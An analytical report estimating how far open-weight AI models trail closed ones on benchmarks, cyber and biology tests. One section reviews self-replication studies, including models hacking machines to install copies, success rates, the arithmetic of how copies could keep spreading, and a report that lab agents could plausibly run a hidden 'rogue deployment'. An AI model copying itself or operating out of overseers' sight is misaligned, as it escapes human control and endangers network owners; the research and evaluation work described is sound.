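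Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, using METR's data to September 2026, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months. Mozilla advocates for open models, and METR's published measurements suggest a longer lag. If an open-weight model started from Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes and improved at Mozilla's rate, it would reach eight hours in November 2026, nine months after Opus 4.6 passed that mark. Allowing for the higher scores on METR's newer tasks would shorten the lag to about seven months.

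Results from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) for its own model, GLM-5.2, suggest that the lag depends on the kind of long task. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model scored 74.4%, one point below Claude Opus 4.8, on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that last from hours to dozens of hours. It beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, where a model uses one powerful chip to improve smaller AI models. But on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include building a compiler, it scored half as much as Opus 4.8. AISI and Irregular saw a similar weakness when GLM-5.2 stalled partway through long network attacks.

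### Copying itself on one machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They gave each model tools for running commands on a computer that already held its weights, and instructed it to replicate itself. An attempt succeeded if a separate working copy was running on the machine at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Qwen in 9 of 10. With so few attempts, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and Qwen's from 55% to almost 100%.

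Critics commonly object that the researchers simplified the task and told the models to do it. The models didn't have to break into another computer, pay for one or get past any security. Copying a model's files and starting a second server is ordinary system administration, so the result is better evidence that the models can use a command line than that they could escape control. Pan and colleagues also report that the models could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create chains of copies, but this too was in a test environment.

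The models were told to replicate. This matters less for assessing misuse, because a criminal would give the same instruction, but it matters a great deal for assessing whether a model would spread against its operator's wishes. The simplified test setting weakens the evidence for both risks.

A larger study from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), again gave each system ten attempts. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, succeeded in 70% of theirs. Models could replicate themselves once their average score on general ability tests passed a certain level, which suggests that self-replication comes with general competence and doesn't need special training. The relationship was loose, however, as Qwen2.5 32B needed on average 5.5 fewer steps than the larger Qwen2.5 72B.

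### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, copying model weights out of a protected system, starting copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. In one family of tasks, a model has to deploy a copy of itself across a network, and the copy then has to do the same. Where possible, AISI simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

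RepliBench, like the substitute tasks used in biology, is better at ruling out danger than at demonstrating it, because a model that can do each part of self-replication might still fail to combine them. Black and colleagues tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of solving tasks within ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

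Kimi K2 Thinking had about the same time horizon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an open-weight model may have had similar replication skills by November 2025. In December 2025, AISI reported that two frontier models had passed more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It also said that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, and that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

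One of RepliBench's four areas, obtaining model weights, hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the model or anyone helping it could download the weights from Hugging Face. A closed model that tried to spread would first have to steal its weights from the company that guards them.

### Spreading by hacking

In May 2026, the American non-profit Palisade Research added the step missing from the Fudan tests, breaking into another computer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract login details, and start a working copy of an AI model on the compromised machine. The copy could then attack another target. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, installed a Qwen model.

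| Attacking model | Weights copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6% to 19% |

A 27-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4 but far worse than Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a success rate of about 5% for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, well below that of the Qwen model a year later. The article also stresses that Palisade instructed the models to replicate, so the experiment measured ability, not inclination. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) adds that the researchers planted the flaws in the target machines.

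The agent in another 2026 study had a similar success rate. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, it found a vulnerability about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time, and then copied itself in 88% of cases using ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for the whole attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers this high enough to be concerning and low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future open-weight models.

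The number of copies of such a model grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. That average is the number of machines a copy attacks, multiplied by the share that are both vulnerable and able to run the model, multiplied by the success rate on those machines. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs to attack just over three suitable machines. If only one machine in a hundred is suitable, it needs to attack more than 300, and each failed attack could alert someone.

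The strongest open-weight models are the best able to break into networks, but their hardware needs make them the hardest to spread. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Copying the files over a one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours, and few hacked machines could run the model. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes up less than 20 gigabytes and would copy in under three minutes. A large model could still direct the attack from a rented server and install a smaller one on each hacked machine, much as Opus 4.6 did.

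A September 2025 study cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argues that the ability to copy itself doesn't make a system dangerous on its own, and that autonomy, persistence, goals and access to tools matter much more. Tests of closed models cover these qualities better. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged it plausible that agents at these companies had a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing, and could have done so. The study covered no Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models.

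### No agreed danger level

In biology and hacking, the lag can be measured from the release dates of closed models. All five trigger models set off safeguards in one of those two areas, and none did so for autonomy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has danger thresholds for AI self-improvement but none for self-replication, which it lists only as a subject for further research.

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, and people disagree about whether its models have crossed it. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to check.

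METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. One measure, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of two years of progress in one year, and the uncertainty extends well to either side.

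In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. The public can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the speed-up.

The threshold would be a poor starting point for measuring how far behind open-weight models are, even if Anthropic declared it crossed. It describes a company's rate of progress, which depends on its researchers, computing power and unpublished methods as well as its models. An equally capable open-weight model might speed up research a great deal at a large rival laboratory and hardly at all for someone with one rented server. Anthropic's precautions for the threshold are to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own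 AI development. Public weights cannot be protected from theft, and every organisation that downloads them would have to adopt the monitoring separately.

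## Pooled scores and how many months behind they put open models

Most of the lags described so far come from matching an open-weight model to a closed one on a single kind of test. Several organisations instead pool many tests into one ability score per model, then work out when closed models first reached the open-weight model's score. Their estimates range from three to ten months, and estimates for the same open-weight model can differ by several months.

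### One score from many tests

CAISI's pooling method, item response theory, comes from exam marking. Percentages can't rank two students who sat different exams, because one exam may have been harder. The theory gets around this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance p that a model solves a task is

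p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. This is the one-parameter version of the theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. Other versions also let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

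For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that fit best. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because CAISI can estimate a task's difficulty from the models that attempted it. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) so that 285 hacking puzzles don't outweigh a few dozen maths questions.

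The published scores use a scale like chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true factor could be from about 11 to 18, assuming independent errors.

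A factor of 14 in the odds of solving each task produces a much smaller difference in a benchmark's average. Suppose V4 Pro solves a benchmark's three tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time, for an average of about 69%. The success rates on the very easy task and the very hard one differ much less between the models than the rate on the middle task.

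A pooled score also averages over differences between subjects. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 39 percentage points on capture-the-flag tasks, but the two models tied on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition maths problems. The formula uses one ability value for both subjects, so a model that is strong at maths and weak at hacking gets a score that describes neither skill well.

### From a score to a date

CAISI converts scores into months with a trend line. It fits a straight line to the scores over time of American models that each scored higher than every earlier American model. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI started the line at o1, OpenAI's first frontier model trained to reason at length. An open-weight model's lag is the time from the date the line reaches its score to the date of its release. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was about eight months behind, at the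 level of GPT-5.

GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 is on the trend line, a 460-point gap that equals eight months implies that the closed frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals only about half a month. The choice of tests can easily change the estimated lag by more than that.

Closed models improve in jumps, and an open-weight model often scores between two of them, so its measured lag depends on which one it is compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's (2026) own way of pooling benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6's lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

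All of these lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight models, and they leave out every closed model that no open-weight model has matched yet. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes this from the question of when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones, which can't be answered yet.

### The estimates side by side

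*How far behind are open models* bases its estimate on about 110 gaps between closed and open-weight models, without using a pooled score. On most benchmarks, it marks every five percentage points and records when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each mark. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several marks in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those marks counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

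Two further estimates cover hacking alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 hacking tasks, with ten security professionals taking part. It found that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

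| Estimate by | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Not specified | About 4 |
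| Epoch AI | Best models up to October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models generally | Cyber | 5.7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best models in early 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best models in early 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

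The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and 2026, Epoch AI found that it grew slightly, and *How far behind are open models* found that it had grown since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. These findings are compatible, because AISI measured only hacking and the other two analyses came out before GLM-5.2.

The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from three months to four, is too small to show much. Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as new results come in, which changes the distances between old models. For example, o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5 in the earlier edition and about 3 points below in the later one. The average gap between open and closed models was about 7 points in the earlier edition and 8 in the later one, but points aren't comparable between the two.

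The conversion from points to months is also imprecise. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points would equal about eight months, twice the average lag Epoch AI reports. The lag probably depends heavily on when Epoch AI counts one model as having matched another. The interval for Kimi K2.6's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

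### Why one model gets several lags

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models nearly twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle, who worked on the analysis, says in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese developers appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The article reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis matched GLM-5.2 to a Western model released about four months earlier, and argues that the true Western lead is probably longer.

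CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that argument. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind or less. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, no better than V4 Pro and well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 scored in May. Private tests can also be biased the other way. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, and any advantage from this would make closed models seem further ahead than they are.

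CAISI used different sets of tests to estimate V4 Pro's lag of eight months in May and GLM-5.2's lag of six months in July. The May set included an abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and the July set had no such test. Some of the apparent improvement could be due to dropping a test on which Chinese models did badly.

The token budget can matter even more than the choice of tests. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. A comparison that gave an open-weight model a smaller budget than a closed one would mostly measure the difference in budget. The lag Lyptus found for open models equals one doubling time, so those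 models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

The estimated lag also depends on whether one counts closed models that the public can't use. CAISI's May trend line included only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 17 days before V4 Pro came out. CAISI's July report includes Mythos Preview in its results. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi grants that one could put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, but only by ignoring Mythos-class models and counting from public release dates. Developers have models before they release them, so counting from the date a model first worked internally would lengthen every lag.

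For defenders, the restricted models belong in the count, because some of them use that access to prepare.

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are the hardest to reconcile. CAISI's estimate of four months is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview, which was about four and a half months old when Z.ai published the weights. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from that release, points to about February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

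Both figures could fit a model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. Its lag would be under five months counting from the model that narrowly beat it, and nearly seven counting from the last generation it had clearly overtaken. The tests also differ. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Most of them measure exploit construction, which is GLM-5.3's strength in Anthropic's tests but a relative weakness in Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5.

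### DeepSeek's claim of near parity

DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 implies a lag of about two months, a quarter of CAISI's eight. CAISI's results on each benchmark explain most of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three maths competitions | 96% to 97% | 92% to 95% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% |
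| Capture-the-flag tasks | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% |

Without the last three rows, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are about level, as DeepSeek claimed. With them, V4 Pro is 199 points behind, so Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro's overall score was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.4 mini's.

CAISI has good reason to rely on the last three rows. Under the item response formula, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. A task that a model solves 96% of the time therefore gives only about 15% as much information as one it solves half the time, so the maths competitions can barely separate the two models.

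But the result then depends heavily on a few tests. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test, so it had a fifth of the total weight, as much as all three maths competitions together. That weighting is defensible for measuring general ability, but scores on abstract puzzles are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone attack a network.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores also drew criticism in the comments on *How far behind are open models*. One commenter noted that CAISI's figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. CAISI had explained that it averages the results differently. The difference matters little when comparing models that CAISI tested itself, but it makes CAISI's scores hard to combine with anyone else's. One author called including them "not ideal" for that reason.

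The same exchange shows how much the estimated lag depends on the dating method. If V4 Pro's 46% counted, the paper's method would credit it with reaching levels that closed models first reached five months earlier, in November 2025. At some lower levels, the lag would be eight or nine months. The test on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by the most can therefore support a lag of either five or eight months.

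CAISI used the item response model to estimate V4 Pro's results on the capture-the-flag tasks that V4 Pro never attempted. This formula predicts a model's chance of solving a task from the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The resulting cyber score of 32% is a reasonable estimate if the formula fits V4 Pro well, but it can't be used to check the formula, and CAISI gave no margin of error. V4 Pro also had no ExploitBench result in July, so its cyber standing at CAISI is based on part of one benchmark.

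AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on cyber capability, which implies a lag of five months. Clark (2026) interpreted the same results in *Import AI 465* as placing V4 Pro somewhere between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of five to eight and a half months.

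## How long after a closed model triggered safeguards an open one matched it

Pooled scores put open-weight models three to ten months behind, but they don't show when the abilities that led developers to add safeguards first appeared in a model anyone could download. Finding out requires pairing each of the five trigger models with the first open-weight model that matched it, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

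### What counts as a match

An equal score on one benchmark is the weakest kind of match. SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The comparison in circulation came from the security company Semgrep, which tested only for a type of website flaw that lets a visitor see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32% to 37%.

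These are F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws a model finds (recall, R) with the share of its reports that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model can score 39% by finding 80% of the flaws while raising nearly three false alarms for each real flaw it finds, or by finding 39% of the flaws with 39% of its reports correct. An attacker would probably prefer a model with the first result, and a busy maintainer might prefer one with the second. Neither figure measures whether GLM-5.2 could build an attack, the ability that had worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

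A match is more informative if the open and closed models perform equally well on the tests the developer relied on when it added safeguards, because the developer chose those tests for their relevance to the danger. Outsiders can rarely check this because some of the tests are private and others are sessions with experts that produce findings but no score.

The strongest kind of match also requires equal elicitation for both models and a stated margin of error. Japan's AI Safety Institute showed in October 2026 how much elicitation can matter. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute first measured GLM-5.3 at 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the older GLM-5.2 at 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it wrote there received no points.

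The institute then changed three settings that control whether a model's reasoning is on and carries over between steps. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong closed model, scored 5.22, so GLM-5.3 went from far below it to well above it without any change to its weights. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the institute reran only the two GLM models under the new settings.

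Even with equal elicitation, a small difference between two scores doesn't show that the models match, because very unequal models can score alike when the margin of error is wide. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance how large a shortfall still counts as a match, and claiming a match only if the data rule out a larger one.

### The five trigger models

| Trigger model | Date | First open-weight candidate | Weights public | Months between | Strength of match |
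|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (biology) | 22 May 2025 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Opus 4 refused too many questions to compare |
| ChatGPT agent (biology) | 17 July 2025 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Only indirect evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (cyber) | 5 February 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 4.3 | Good on separate tasks, unproven on long attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (cyber) | 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | 4.7 | Good on building exploits, unknown on networks |
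| GPT-6 Astra (cyber) | 3 September 2026 | None | None | More than 3 by early December | No match shown |

The second column gives the date the developer released each model or, for Mythos Preview, announced it. Developers finish models before these dates, so counting from the day each model was finished would give longer intervals.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2

AISI found that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex performed comparably on its separate hacking tasks with the same token budget. It made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

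But AISI used its own tasks, not OpenAI's, so the match doesn't cover the tests behind OpenAI's decision. GLM-5.2 also did worse on simulated networks than on individual tasks, and OpenAI's description of its High threshold includes long attacks.

Kimi K3 gives a rough upper limit on the interval. Its weights were due by 27 July, 5.7 months after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. It finished The Last Ones, which no model had done before Mythos Preview, and completed one of Irregular's attack scenarios, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. An open-weight model therefore probably matched GPT-5.3-Codex on both kinds of test within six months, and on separate tasks in a little over four months.

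### Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Anthropic had no suitable benchmark when it restricted Mythos Preview. It called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), after having it search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Cheng and colleagues later explained that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following month, so an open model that matches Mythos Preview on either one has matched it on a test that Anthropic adopted after its decision.

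Kimi K3 was the first to match Mythos Preview, 3.6 months after the announcement, but only by the weakest standard. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, which is statistically compatible with the three completions Mythos Preview achieved in April. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a month later, finished the same network in 6 of 10 runs. If Kimi K3 and the newer version were equally good, a gap as large as 6 completions to 1 would occur only about 6% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

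The April version is the fairer comparison because it led Anthropic to restrict access. Kimi K3 still produced no complete exploits in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate, because it built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's September test.

Other counts seem to contradict this but are consistent with two models of similar ability. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 did so on seven. But Mythos Preview had six attempts at each flaw, three in each of two set-ups, and GLM-5.3 had one. At its September success rate of 13.7% per attempt, Mythos Preview would be expected to exploit about 5.6 flaws with one attempt at each, and about 24 with six attempts if every flaw were equally easy for it to exploit.

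The count of 21 is also close to the expected 24, which suggests that Mythos Preview's successes were spread over many flaws. A correlation of about 0.1 between attempts on the same flaw would produce this pattern. The margin of error on the difference between the two models is then about 6 points, compared with nearly 11 points at a correlation of 0.5. With the 6-point margin, the data narrowly support the claim that GLM-5.3 is at least half as successful as Mythos Preview, but not that it is at least four-fifths as successful. The calculation assumes that Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in much the same way in May and September.

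GLM-5.3 is a little further behind on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, while Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 within six hours. Mythos Preview would presumably have solved more in six hours, so the true gap is probably wider. Z.ai may also have counted tasks solved through an unintended flaw, in which case the comparable figure for Mythos Preview is 226. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 15 tasks through the intended flaw.

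CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by about four months. Because those systems had improved since April, GLM-5.3 could have reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict access that month and still be well behind the models Anthropic was restricting by the summer, such as Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 may not have caught up by August if attacking networks or finding flaws counts as much as building exploits. It has no published result on The Last Ones, and Barry put it six to seven months behind on a broader cyber index.

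### The empty biology rows

Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4 included its own trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring bioweapons. Comparing an open-weight model on that evidence would require a similar trial, and the only public uplift trials of open-weight models seem to be Meta's 2024 studies of Llama 3, which is older than Opus 4. SecureBio's written tests can't be used for the comparison instead, because Opus 4 refused so many of the questions.

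ChatGPT agent's row is empty because OpenAI's gpt-oss study compared open-weight models with o3 instead. Open-weight models had probably not caught up with ChatGPT agent 19 days after its launch, when OpenAI published gpt-oss. Even the version of gpt-oss retrained for biology did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

By the end of July 2026, Kimi K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.5 on two of SecureBio's tests. If GPT-5.5 knew at least as much biology as ChatGPT agent had nine months earlier, an open-weight model had matched ChatGPT agent's knowledge within about a year. That assumption may be wrong, because OpenAI's models don't improve at biology with every release. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.5 on one of the same tests. ChatGPT agent could also browse the web and operate a computer, which Kimi K3 couldn't do in those tests.

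The interval for ChatGPT agent is therefore between three weeks and a year, a range too wide to compare with the cyber intervals. One useful measurement still missing is a test of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, with refusals removed, on the same questions that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025.

### GPT-6 Astra

In published results, open-weight models are well behind GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios, The Straits Times reports, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, though the scenarios were not identical. The 95% confidence intervals are 55% to nearly 100% for Astra and 5% to 54% for GLM-5.3.

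If a match with Astra takes as long as the two cyber matches in the table, it will come between 12 and 24 January 2027. Two intervals are a weak basis for a forecast, and a match could easily take longer. Moonshot and MiniMax both say they limited the hacking skills of their latest models, so the open-weight model with the best general ability may no longer be the best at hacking. But a developer could restore what a filter removed through further training, as Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 suggests.

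### When the trigger was a precaution

The safeguards on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex were precautions, so matching one of these models raises the same doubt about an open-weight model's safety but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

Later evidence can reduce that doubt. The laboratory trial with novices, which included Opus 4 among its models, found no gain on its main outcome, although it couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. If novices gained little from Opus 4, an equally capable open-weight model released a year later would be less worrying than Opus 4's safety level suggests.

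Sceptics make a similar argument about hacking. As Epoch AI describes it, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with classifiers and monitoring, so the lack of a catastrophe is partly evidence that safeguards work. GPT-5.5 also achieved far fewer complete exploits than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is a better test of the sceptics' argument, because anyone can run it without supervision. The lack of a known disaster since August is some evidence for their view, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

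The same doubt justifies more caution before publishing weights than before launching a closed service. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and it takes six months to find out. The developer of a closed model can then restrict it. If an open-weight model remained useful to attackers for three years, its expected period of harm would be six times as long. The ratio would be smaller if defenders adapted quickly, but it doesn't depend on the 10%, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree on this point.

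Mythos Preview is a different case because Anthropic had watched it build complete attacks. If an open model matches it, other people can build such attacks too, and the remaining uncertainty is how many will do so and how well defended their targets are.

### Were the months worth having?

Both cyber intervals are under five months, and the pessimistic reading is that safeguards only postponed the problem. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about three months later.

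Keeping Mythos Preview from the public doesn't seem to have lengthened the interval much either. Few outsiders could query the model, so rivals had little chance to train on its answers. Yet GLM-5.3 caught up with it almost as quickly as GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was generally available. Two cases can't settle the question, and rivals could still learn from public models, but restricting access may affect who gets the head start more than how long it lasts.

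The blogger joshuasaxe181906, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, takes the pessimistic reading further, arguing that restricting Mythos hurt defenders because most of them had no access to it while attackers could run near-frontier open-weight models out of sight. The post predicts a black market in hosted open-weight models, like the existing trade in malware and stolen logins. This is plausible, since Google's analysts have already found criminals selling jailbroken public models as hacking tools. The claim that GLM-5.2 could carry out long security tasks at the level of Claude Code is less convincing, because the model completed none of Irregular's scenarios.

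Defenders outside Anthropic's programme also had alternatives. Sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It was much weaker than Mythos Preview at finishing exploits, but defenders may not need a finished exploit to find and repair a flaw. Refusals and classifiers on closed models were still an obstacle, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

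The optimistic reading relies mainly on Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is Anthropic's own count, and the company has an interest in showing that its restriction worked. The total averages about 57 a day from the announcement to late September. Someone still had to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it.

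The number of flaws fixed in time matters more than the number found. For illustration, if maintainers had fixed 60% of the flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and 70% of users had installed the fixes, the head start would have removed 42% of the exposure. The rest would have been open to anyone whose model could find the same flaws. Published fixes can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 built working Firefox attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users.

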